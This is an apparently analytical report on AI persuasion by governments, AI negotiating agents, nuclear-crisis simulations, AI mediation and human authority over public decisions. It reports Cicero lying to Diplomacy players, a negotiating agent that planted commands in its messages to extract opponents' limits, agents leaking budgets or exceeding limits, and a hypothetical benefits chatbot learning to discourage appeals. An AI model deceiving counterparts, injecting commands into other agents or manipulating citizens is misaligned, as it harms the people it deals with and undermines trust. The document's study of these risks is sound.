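Suppose a million people vote in a referendum, and without AI the result would be 492,000 in favour and 508,000 against. The government wants a yes vote and has a persuasive chatbot. Of every hundred voters who talk to the chatbot, three switch from no to yes, an effect similar in size to the American result. In Lin and colleagues' study, about a third of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, about 14% remained after five to ten months.

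| Who talks to the chatbot, and when | Voters who switch | Yes votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, just before the vote | 30,000 | 522,000 | Passes |
| Everyone, a month before | 10,000 | 502,000 | Passes |
| Everyone, five to ten months before | About 4,000 | About 496,000 | Fails |
| One in ten, just before the vote | 3,000 | 495,000 | Fails |
| One in ten, a month before | 1,000 | 493,000 | Fails |

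To win, the government needs just over 8,000 people to switch. That means reaching about 27% of voters in the last few days, or 80% of them a month earlier. If the vote were closer, at 498,000 to 502,000, reaching 10% of them just before the vote would be enough.

The example's assumptions favor the chatbot. The experiments measured movement in points on a scale, and someone who moves from 20 to 23 still votes no. The other side would also campaign, perhaps with its own chatbot.

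However, a government can also win by getting its existing supporters to vote. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to people in the United Kingdom about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Most of this effect came from people who already sympathised with the cause. Concentrating on facts about the issue was the most effective approach for changing opinions but the least effective at getting signatures. An experiment that measures only opinions could therefore misjudge a system's effect on turnout.

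### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that these results are weak evidence about politics outside the laboratory. The participants were paid and had agreed to spend several minutes on a political conversation, while an ordinary voter can close the window. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 by traditional methods. It still concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat, because nobody had a good way of getting large numbers of people to talk to them.

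People may also avoid such chatbots on purpose. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found some reluctance of this kind in Germany, and few Colombians voted for Gaitana.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen to 0.4 points, which could have been chance. Anyone who considers canvassing worthwhile can't dismiss AI because its effects fade, but a single conversation in spring is unlikely to decide an election in autumn.

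The sceptics are probably right about campaign chatbots that people have to seek out. But the AI in the *Nature* study persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to, according to Nature Asia (2025). This makes the sceptics less convincing when they suggest that people changed their views only because they were off guard.

### When people have to talk to the system

Tax and benefits offices have an audience because people have to deal with them. People who want a pension must apply to the pension office, and if an AI system handles applications, they must talk to it. A system that processed every tax return would reach most adults. Hardly anyone has to use a general advice chatbot such as MyCity, which received too few questions to change many votes.

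The fading of persuasive effects would also matter less, because some benefits claimants have to report every month and so would have a conversation with the system within a few weeks of any election. No experiment has yet shown whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect, maintain it or annoy people.

A public office also has people's files. The small effect of tailoring in the experiments is only partly reassuring, because the models knew things like the participant's age and party, but not whether the participant owed back taxes, had a disabled child or was waiting for a visa decision. It would be hard to test the use of such information ethically. The files might matter most for choosing whom to approach and when. A government could have the system mention the election only to people who had just received a grant, and the petition experiments suggest that reminding likely supporters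 to act could be very effective.

The AI systems in the experiments also had no power over the people they talked to. Someone waiting for an AI system to decide their housing benefit claim may politely agree with it, sign what it suggests or keep quiet about a complaint without being persuaded of anything, and an opinion survey wouldn't detect that compliance.

Long messages aren't essential to persuasion, since the slowed-down AI, writing about 55 words at a time, was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. This matters for a government office because somebody who wants a parking permit will not read 294 words about transport policy, let alone six messages of that length, and an office that tried it would get complaints. It is still reasonable to argue that a government chatbot would be less persuasive, because people who distrust the government might trust its chatbot less than a stranger's.

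The sceptics' case is weakest for people inside government, because ministers and directors are paid to read arguments. SKAI gives Samruk-Kazyna's board an opinion on every item. If board members respond as the participants did, an opinion with forty claims will persuade them more than one with ten, whether or not the extra thirty are true. They may resist better because they know more. In the 2026 study, AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But 5.4 points is still a considerable lead, and few ministers know much about every item on the agenda.

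### Explaining, advocating and manipulating

An official system has to be able to talk about policy, which can mean explaining it or advocating it. Suppose the government proposes to raise the pension age from 65 to 67, and a woman of 63 asks the pension office's chatbot how this would affect her. The chatbot explains the policy if it tells her when the change would start, whether it covers her and how much money she would lose. It advocates the policy if it tries to win her support, for example by describing the strain on public finances at length and her own loss in half a sentence.

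A chatbot promoting a pension reform manipulates a woman if it falsely tells her that the pension fund will be empty next year, or if it sees in her file that she has asked to retire early because of illness and hints that requests like hers depend on the reform. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. In Robert Noggle's influential 1996 account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator thinks they should be. That fits an operator who writes a dishonest system prompt. It fits less well if the chatbot picked up the habit in training and nobody intended it, although the woman would be just as misled. For a public office, it seems better to judge what the system said and left out than to look for an intention.

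Advocacy by a government is often legitimate. Ministers defend their policies in public, and a health service would do its job badly if it gave both sides equal time whenever someone asked about vaccines. But people know that a minister is defending a policy, and they can hear the opposition too. The woman at the pension office had gone there for information about her own pension, not to hear a policy defended.

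Courts have already had to distinguish informing voters from campaigning. In *Stanson v. Mott* (1976), California's Supreme Court considered a parks director who had spent public money promoting a bond issue that would pay for parks. It held that an agency may give voters a fair presentation of the facts but may not campaign with public money unless the law clearly authorises it. In difficult cases, the court looked at the style, tenor and timing of the material.

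Style and tone would be poor guides to whether a conversational AI system is explaining a policy or advocating for it. The most effective way to change opinions in the experiments was to supply a lot of information in a civil tone, which looks just like explaining. An auditor would learn more by asking the system about the pension reform, then changing its documents so that the government now opposes the reform, and asking again. The facts about who would lose money should be the same in both answers. If the losses move from the end of the answer to the beginning, the system has been advocating for the government's position.

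### Rules for official systems

The most common proposal is to tell people they are dealing with AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Everyone read an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support rose by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the three groups. However, older people reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

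Results from other studies differ. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human, especially a human expert. A label might therefore slightly reduce an official chatbot's influence, but this effect is not reliable. Labels are still worth having because people are entitled to know whether a person has read what they wrote. Disclosing the system's aim as well, such as an operator's instruction to support the reform, would be more useful. Even that might not make the chatbot much less persuasive, since Lin and colleagues' participants knew what their chatbots were trying to do.

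A ban on campaigning would do more. Many countries already restrict what officials can do before a vote. In the United Kingdom, public bodies may not publish promotional material about a referendum in the 28 days before it. That period is too short for an AI system. If a third of a conversation's effect lasts a month, a conversation on the last permitted day would still have about that much effect when people voted, which was enough to change the result in the example above. An official system that deals with individuals should not campaign at any time, and ministers can make the government's case themselves.

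Somebody would have to check that the system complied. Publishing every transcript would let journalists and opposition parties check, but it would also expose details of people's health, debts and families. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example conversations from their study. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, does not allow researchers to share the rest, partly because of the personal data and partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their results to train a more persuasive model. A government could instead let an independent auditor read a random sample, and publish the auditor's test conversations in full. The auditor could also count and fact-check the claims, as the researchers did.

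Limits on the use of personal data would reduce persuasion only slightly if tailoring arguments to individuals is as weak as it appears, but they would do more to reduce pressure and selective targeting. A simple rule would let the system use a person's file only to handle the case they came about. For example, a pension chatbot could use a woman's date of birth to calculate her pension but could not use her illness to choose an argument, and nobody could search the files for likely supporters.

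Vargiu and Nai also want developers to disclose what they train their systems to achieve. Governments should do the same, because an office could unintentionally train a system to persuade. Suppose a benefits agency rewards its chatbot whenever a conversation ends without an appeal. The training would favour whatever makes people give up, including confident statements that their case is hopeless. The agency could reward correct answers instead, but it would have to pay people to check them, while counting appeals is free.

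## Experiments on AI systems that negotiate

A minister who negotiates a contract or a treaty has to persuade people and also decide what to offer, what to keep secret and when to walk away. AI systems can now do all of this well enough to close most deals. Their terms depend on the model, a few lines of instructions and whether the other side can trick them into revealing the worst offer they would accept.

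### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power before the First World War and compete for territory. They talk in private, write down their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. Players need allies to win, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises. In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, the first AI system to match good human players at the full game, including its conversations.

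Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, combined a language model with a separate planner. The planner used the board and the conversation to predict each player's next move, then searched for a move that would do well against those predictions. The language model wrote messages to fit that move and the move Cicero was trying to get from the other player. Filters rejected drafts that made no sense or would have hurt Cicero's position. Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 online games, where it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

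Meta called Cicero largely honest, because its messages had to match the moves it was planning when it wrote them. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, disputes this with examples from Cicero's games. Playing as France in one game, Cicero agreed with Germany to attack England through the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend that sea. On another occasion, it went offline for ten minutes and told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

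The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, and good players do it, so these examples don't show that Cicero would lie for a foreign ministry. But even its sincere promises would be a problem there. Cicero recalculated its plans as new messages arrived, so it could promise to support an ally, intending to do so, and drop the plan minutes later when it found a better move. Other governments would soon refuse to sign agreements with a government that changed its mind that often.

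Cicero's conversation also contributed less to its victories than the headlines suggested. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them through strategy but had trouble deceiving or persuading them.

### Better instructions and stronger models

Today's language models can bargain without a separate planner. In one of the largest tests, MIT researchers had 253 people from more than 50 countries write instructions for a negotiating agent, then made every agent bargain against every other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) covers about 120,000 of these negotiations, over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. All the agents used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from their instructions.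 *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives later totals of 182,812 negotiations and 286 entrants.

Agents instructed to be friendly reached agreement more often. When the parties could trade one issue for another, such as a lower rent for a longer lease, the friendly agents earned more overall as a result. But when negotiations ended in a deal, assertive agents got better terms than friendly ones. A government might therefore want an assertive agent when it can easily buy from someone else, and a friendly one when it needs a vaccine from its only maker.

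The agent that claimed the most for itself put commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then offered worse terms than it had revealed it would accept, the agent asked how it was supposed to do that. Its opponents rated it in the bottom 4% of agents to deal with, which ruined its overall ranking. The overall winner worked out its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer, and its instructions protected those notes from opponents. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still ranked in the 93rd percentile for the share it claimed.

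The outcome of a negotiation also depends on which model each side uses. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over the prices of real cars, electronics and houses. Weaker models earned 7% to 14% less when selling to DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, than DeepSeek-R1 earned when selling to a copy of itself. Weaker buyers lost less, paying 1% to 2% more.

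In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings. The agents made 186 real deals, worth just over $4,000, without checking with the employees. In parallel runs that didn't count, Anthropic randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5 or the less powerful Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus, with the same buyer and seller.

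People represented by Haiku rated their deals just as fair. A ministry might likewise fail to notice that a supplier's agent was bargaining better than its own, because it would see only the price it paid, not the price a better agent would have got. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect in this experiment, unlike in the MIT competition, though 69 people may be too few to detect a modest effect.

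More capable models don't always bargain better. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who did not. Alibaba's best model was the weakest seller against the other companies' best models, keeping only 27% of the gains from the deal. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also reports no consistent link between a model's size and its results. Capability mattered more for avoiding losses. In 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money. This happened in 0.6% of negotiations between mid-range models and never between the best ones.

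### How a leaked limit moves a price

Suppose the law allows a state to negotiate with a supplier over the price of a fleet of ambulances. The state will pay up to €100 million, and the supplier will accept as little as €80 million. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. At €90 million, each side gains €10 million, while at €97 million the state gains €3 million and the supplier €17 million. A count of negotiations that ended in agreement would include both deals as successes, although taxpayers would pay €7 million more for the same ambulances in the second.

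The supplier does not know the state's limit. Suppose it thinks every figure between 80 and 100 is equally likely and can make one final offer, which the state will accept if the price is within the limit.

| Price the supplier asks | Chance of acceptance, limit unknown | Expected gain, limit unknown | Gain if it knows the limit is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 75% | 3.75 | 5 |
| 90 | 50% | 5 | 10 |
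| 97 | 15% | 2.55 | 17 |

If the supplier doesn't know the state's limit, its best price is 90, because the state would probably refuse anything much higher. If the supplier tricks the state's agent into revealing that limit, as the MIT entrant did to its opponents, it does better to demand 97.

In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, some sellers asked early for the buyer's budget, and many buyer agents revealed it despite instructions not to unless necessary. The sellers then raised their offers towards that figure, sometimes above the listed retail price. Buyers with generous budgets also haggled less. Their average discount was up to nine percentage points smaller than that of buyers with tight budgets.

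Leaking the state's price limit does less damage if the state might still walk away. A supplier that knows the limit and holds out for 97 gains 17 if the state accepts and nothing if it leaves, whereas settling at 90 gains it a certain 10. Holding out is worthwhile only if the chance that the state accepts is above 10/17, or about 59%. A state with a second supplier can push the chance below that. An operator who writes "reach agreement" in the system prompt pushes it towards 100%, and the supplier can find this out by refusing to lower its price.

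The operator would do better to tell the agent to save as much as possible and to specify when it should end the talks. The operator can also keep the real limit out of the prompt. If the agent may agree to prices up to 92 and must ask an official about anything higher, it can't reveal a real limit of 100. A separate program should check the final price, because models sometimes exceed their limits. One small model in Zhu and colleagues' tests exceeded the buyer's budget in nearly 12% of cases.

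### Nuclear crises in simulation

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 simulated military crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would really do, from 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The software occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

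Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases occurred when accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, because it escalated sharply when time was running out. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once it crossed the nuclear threshold it usually went further than announced. A foreign ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines, or Claude only at low stakes, would have misjudged how the model behaves under pressure.

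The rules of the game explain part of this behaviour. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made concessions was playing badly. The prompts described one of the two leaders as having a high tolerance for risk, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. The models, unlike real leaders, also didn't have to live in the country afterwards. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that he ran every game in English.

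Models gave much calmer answers to multiple-choice questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios with no opponent to beat. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers about escalation, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

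The contrast between the two tests suggests that the goal an operator sets, including how that goal defines winning, could matter as much as the choice of model. Neither test shows what a model would recommend in a real crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model would probably influence such a decision by advising them.

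The questions about arms control were closer to everyday diplomacy. Models could only cooperate with an agreement or refuse, and some refused about 70% of the time. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of these questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as a human diplomat often would. The original format had therefore made some models look less cooperative than they were.

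### A mediator that drafts the text

An AI system can also help people reach agreement without representing any of them. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and described it in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts statements for the whole group, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The members rank the most promising drafts and criticise the top one, and the system revises it in response.

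More than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The groups also ended up less divided, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports, and after the round of criticism the statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight. But the lead over humans was modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants the researchers had assigned to the job, so a professional might have done better than the machine.

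Diplomats already use a similar method. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators kept a single draft agreement, asked Egypt and Israel to criticise it, and rewrote it about 23 times in 13 days. Software could produce each new draft in seconds and take in criticism from hundreds of people. Tessler and colleagues considered this a bigger opportunity than outperforming human mediators.

The main objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted people to deliberate for the sake of consensus. The participants also have no direct contact with one another, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, so nobody has to answer another person's argument.

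A statement can also win wide support by being vague. In 1967, the UN Security Council unanimously called on Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict", without saying whether this meant all of them, and governments have argued about the meaning ever since. The Council might not have agreed on anything clearer, so vagueness can be useful. But diplomats chose those words knowing what they left open, whereas a system that searches for the most popular draft could leave a similar gap without anyone noticing.

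Another limitation is that people still have to read, write and come back for every round. *Habermolt* (2026) explores handing this work to AI representatives. This would save people a lot of time, but the Habermas Machine is fairly safe because the people concerned read each statement and can reject it.

### Who can bind a state

A group loses little time if it rejects the Habermas Machine's draft, but a treaty can bind a country for decades, so international law limits who can sign one. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit their state because of their office. Other representatives usually need "full powers", a document in which the state names a person to act for it. An AI system could negotiate and draft a treaty, but a human would have to sign it because an AI system is not a person. If someone without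 authority concludes a treaty, it has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

A remark can legally bind a country if the right official makes it. In 1919, Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. In 1933, the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that his reply bound Norway. A foreign minister who let a chatbot answer other governments in the minister's name would risk binding the country with every reassuring message.

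A mandate sets out what a negotiator should seek and where to stop, but it may not protect the state if the negotiator ignores it. Under Article 47 of the convention, a state can't get out of a treaty because its representative broke a specific restriction, unless it had told the other side about the restriction beforehand. A state therefore couldn't rely on a limit that exists only in a system prompt. But disclosing the limit would weaken the state's bargaining position, as the leak did in the ambulance example.

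Ratification avoids this dilemma. The negotiator signs the treaty, but it binds the state only after the state confirms it, often with parliament's approval. This gives people time to read the final text and reject it. The US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, which President Woodrow Wilson had negotiated in person.

Ratification can also help the negotiator. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being unable to concede can strengthen a negotiator's position, and Robert Putnam applied the idea to treaties and parliaments in 1988. If parliament has to approve the ambulance contract and will reject any price above 92, a supplier that knows this gains nothing by asking for 97. An AI negotiator could use this argument as well as a human could. The argument would stop working if parliament approved whatever the system brought back, which is likely if members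 receive a 900-page text and a fluent summary the day before the vote.

Somebody also has to set the negotiator's goals. In the ambulance example, "the state" might include a finance ministry that wants a low price, a health ministry that wants delivery before winter, and a minister who wants a signing ceremony before the election. A human envoy with conflicting instructions can call the capital and ask which matters most. An AI agent may simply pursue whatever goal the operator wrote down, and a more skilled agent will pursue it more effectively, even if it is the wrong one.

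Small choices in the prompt can have large effects. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the prompts stated how patient each side was. These settings explained 90% of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains, counting only variation due to factors the researchers deliberately changed. An official who types such a number into a prompt could settle much of a contract before the talks begin. The minister responsible should approve that number, and auditors should be able to see it afterwards.

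## The proposal to reserve some public decisions for humans

A parliament can reject a treaty that an AI system has negotiated, but Zeynep Engin, of University College London, and the statistician David Hand think some decisions need more human involvement than a final vote. In *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025), they proposed that certain functions of government stay under human authority however capable AI becomes. They argued that democratic legitimacy requires this. They are right that a person must answer for grave decisions, but it is harder to show that a machine could never have authority. Human involvement also protects people only if the human can do more than sign off on a decision.

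### Which decisions belong in the core

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea of reserving a core of public decisions for humans. A decision belongs in the paper's proposed core if it determines fundamental rights, exercises coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or requires moral judgement that nobody could fully specify in advance. The paper defines fundamental rights as those whose violation a government cannot adequately remedy. It leaves others to work out the exact boundaries in fields such as welfare and immigration.

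Those boundaries matter because nearly everything a government does rests on coercion. Even a parking fine is coercive, since a driver who refuses to pay may eventually lose property to bailiffs. If coercion alone were enough to reserve a decision for humans, a city would need a human to decide every ticket. It would be more practical to treat the conditions as matters of degree and reserve the decisions that strongly meet several of them.

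For a decision in the core, a human must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding". Supervising from a distance or reviewing outputs afterwards is not enough. In a traditional ministry, citizens can trace a decision from a civil servant to a minister, then to parliament and finally to the voters. Engin and colleagues argue that authorisation has to end in a human decision-maker, because a chain that ends in an algorithm does not lead to anyone. Having a second AI system review the first lengthens the chain, but it still does not end in a human.

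The proposal would reserve some public decisions for humans even if machines could make them well. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in the 1970s that computers lack compassion and wisdom and so should never make certain decisions. Engin and colleagues take no position on how well machines decide, so better technology could not refute their argument.

### Why better performance makes checking harder

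Engin and Hand also describe an "Accountability-Capability Paradox", in which a system becomes harder for people to oversee as it performs better. To see why, suppose an official reviews 100,000 recommendations and objects to 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Objections to wrong ones | Objections to right ones | Share of objections that are justified |
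|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

The official is equally skilled in both cases. But with the better system, about 98 of every 100 objections are mistaken, so a sensible manager might tell the official to stop overruling the system.

The objections are still useful if each one sends the file to a second person instead of reversing the recommendation. That person then reads about 5,000 files rather than 100,000, and those files include 90 of the 100 errors. Human review can therefore be useful even when the system is very accurate, provided the second person can recognise an error.

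Engin and colleagues illustrate the paradox with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to people who had received benefits. The government progressively removed human review, and hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful. But Robodebt's method was simple enough for people to question. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was then unemployed for six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had rightly claimed benefits. A caseworker with the person's payslips could have spotted the mistake. Governments may therefore remove human checks even when a system is bad, which is a good reason to protect those checks by law.

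### A licence, an asylum claim and a war

The four conditions give quite different results for three decisions.

| Condition | Renewing a taxi driver's licence | Refusing asylum | Declaring war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | Seldom at stake | Protection from persecution | The lives of soldiers and civilians |
| Coercive power | Very little | Possible detention and deportation | Armed force, perhaps conscription |
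| Irreversible consequences | Unlikely, but a dangerous driver could kill someone | Possible torture or death after deportation | Certain |
| Moral judgement | Little, if the criteria are clear | Whether to believe a frightened person | Whether the aim is worth the deaths |

Software can safely renew most licences by checking that the driver has paid the fee, passed a medical examination and committed no serious offence. But refusing a renewal takes away the driver's living and may depend on whether the driver is a "fit and proper person". A city could therefore let software approve renewals but send every possible refusal to an official. The city would still need to check a sample of the approvals for dangerous drivers.

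Refusing asylum meets all four conditions. Suppose a woman gives two different dates for her arrest. An AI system could search thousands of reports about prisons in her country and find that guards often keep prisoners in darkness, where they lose track of time. The official should have this information but must still decide whether to believe her, knowing that a mistake could send her back to be tortured. Approvals could be automated more. In 2015, Germany recognised many Syrian refugees from a written questionnaire, without interviewing them.

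Declaring war is the clearest case for a human decision, because no court can reverse the deaths that follow. The need for speed seldom justifies delegating the decision to an AI system. For example, the US Congress authorised force against Iraq in October 2002, five months before the invasion.

Speed matters more once fighting starts. Phalanx, a gun that several navies use against incoming missiles, can find a target and fire by itself because the crew may have only seconds to respond. Nobody can be meaningfully present in each decision to fire. A navy can reserve only the decision to switch the gun to automatic for a human, which falls short of what Engin and colleagues require.

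### Why authority might have to be human

One argument for human authority is based on equality. Laws bind even the people who disagree with them, and if one person's judgement always prevailed, everyone else would be that person's inferior. Equal votes avoid this because the losing side has as much say as the winners. Thomas Christiano adds in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that citizens must be able to see that the state treats them as equals, since people disagree about justice and misjudge one another's interests. Under an AI ruler, citizens would not have an equal say, and few could tell whether the AI gave their interests equal weight.

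An AI ruler would not by itself put one citizen above another. Obeying a neighbour with no better claim to rule than yours is humiliating in a way that obeying a traffic light is not. But the people who write the system prompt and train the model could rule everyone else through it. By the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, you are unfree if anyone has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life, even if they are kind and never use it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this definition to AI far more capable than people, and argues that even a perfectly benevolent system would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Equality therefore gives citizens a strong claim to control whatever governs them, but it doesn't show that every official must be human.

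Another argument is that a public decision needs reasons connecting the law and the facts to the particular case. The people affected must have access to those reasons, or they can't tell whether officials are carrying out what parliament decided. Many machine-learning systems rely on statistical resemblance instead. Such a system might reject the woman's asylum claim because it resembles thousands that officials rejected before, but that resemblance doesn't show whether the police in her country are looking for her. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises a similar argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar, that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible.

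John Danaher made a broader version of the argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), using "algocracy" to mean rule by algorithm. He argued that a legitimate procedure must give people a chance to take part and to understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both, even if decisions improve. He thought neither resisting such systems nor accommodating them was likely to work without sacrificing other things people value.

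However, a conversational AI system can write reasons that cite the right statute and the woman's testimony. Those reasons may not describe how it reached its decision, but human officials also invent reasons afterwards, and a court can check both against the case file. A simple program that applies published rules may be easier to follow than an official. The need for public reasons is therefore a strong objection to opaque systems but a much weaker one to simple programs.

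Some people would add that rulers should have to live with the consequences of their decisions. A president who starts a war may lose a son in it, and a minister who mismanages the hospitals may later need treatment in one. An AI system has no family and never falls ill. But requiring officials to share the consequences of their decisions would also disqualify many humans. An asylum officer in Berlin will never face deportation to Eritrea, and most legislators who vote for a war are too old to fight in it. These officials can still lose their jobs or reputations for deciding badly, so the argument is really about accountability.

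### The case for giving a machine authority

The first argument against the proposal is that people sometimes decide badly. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues compared judges in Miami's immigration court. Colombian asylum seekers had an 88% chance of success before one judge and 5% before another in the same building.

Suppose officials wrongly refuse 15% of 10,000 genuine refugees, while an AI system would wrongly refuse 5%. Leaving the decision to the officials would put another 1,000 people in danger, and it would be hard to explain to those people why mistakes are more legitimate when humans make them.

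Human authority is often opaque and unelected too. English juries convict people without giving reasons, and the law generally forbids jurors to reveal their discussions. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that algorithms are often easier than people to explain and correct. If auditors find a bias in a program, engineers may be able to remove it, but removing a judge's bias is much harder. Engin and colleagues concede that well-designed systems can be more consistent than human bureaucracies and easier to inspect and contest, but reply that these improvements don't settle who is accountable for the decision.

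Henrik Skaug Sætra went further in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), in which he imagined AI making government policy. He considered five objections, including that legitimacy requires participation, that machines are not moral beings, and that such a government would lack transparency and accountability. He found none decisive, provided that people chose society's fundamental goals and kept means of control and backup. For example, voters might prioritize reducing unemployment, and the AI system would work out how. But goals and methods are hard to separate. If the system proposed cutting the minimum wage to create jobs, that would raise a question of fairness that the voters had not answered.

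Theodore Lechterman discusses in *The Perfect Politician* (2024) how the appeal of such a system depends partly on why one values democracy. A machine that reliably governed better would be hard to turn down if democracy is valuable only for its results. But if it is also valuable for people to govern themselves as equals, they would lose something even if every policy improved. Similarly, Erman and Furendal warn in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024) that concentrating on good and bad outcomes in AI governance risks overlooking procedure. They consider political legitimacy one of the most important properties of good governance.

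Voters could also choose a machine themselves. For example, 60% of voters in a referendum might approve an AI system to allocate public housing for four years, with a published prompt, regular audits and another vote at the end. The system's authority would then come from the public, as a minister's does. Surveys suggest that few people want AI to replace politicians today, but public opinion could change.

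*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues against using AI to work out what citizens want as a substitute for elections. It argues that there is no pre-existing collective will for a machine to discover, because what "the people" want depends partly on how they are asked and how their answers are combined. In the paper's view, AI summaries of public opinion can help citizens find common ground, but should not produce binding decisions.

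### Does knowing better give a right to rule?

David Estlund gave a famous reply to rule by experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be right, but who made you boss?" A doctor may know that you should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to lock up your cigarettes. Estlund argues that authority must be justifiable to everyone with a reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

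This answers the argument from results when a machine's only claim to authority is that it decides well. The fate of the 1,000 refugees still gives parliament a strong reason to use the system, and parliament might even be wrong to refuse. But their fate doesn't entitle the developer to impose the system on the country. Results also matter to Estlund, who thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance.

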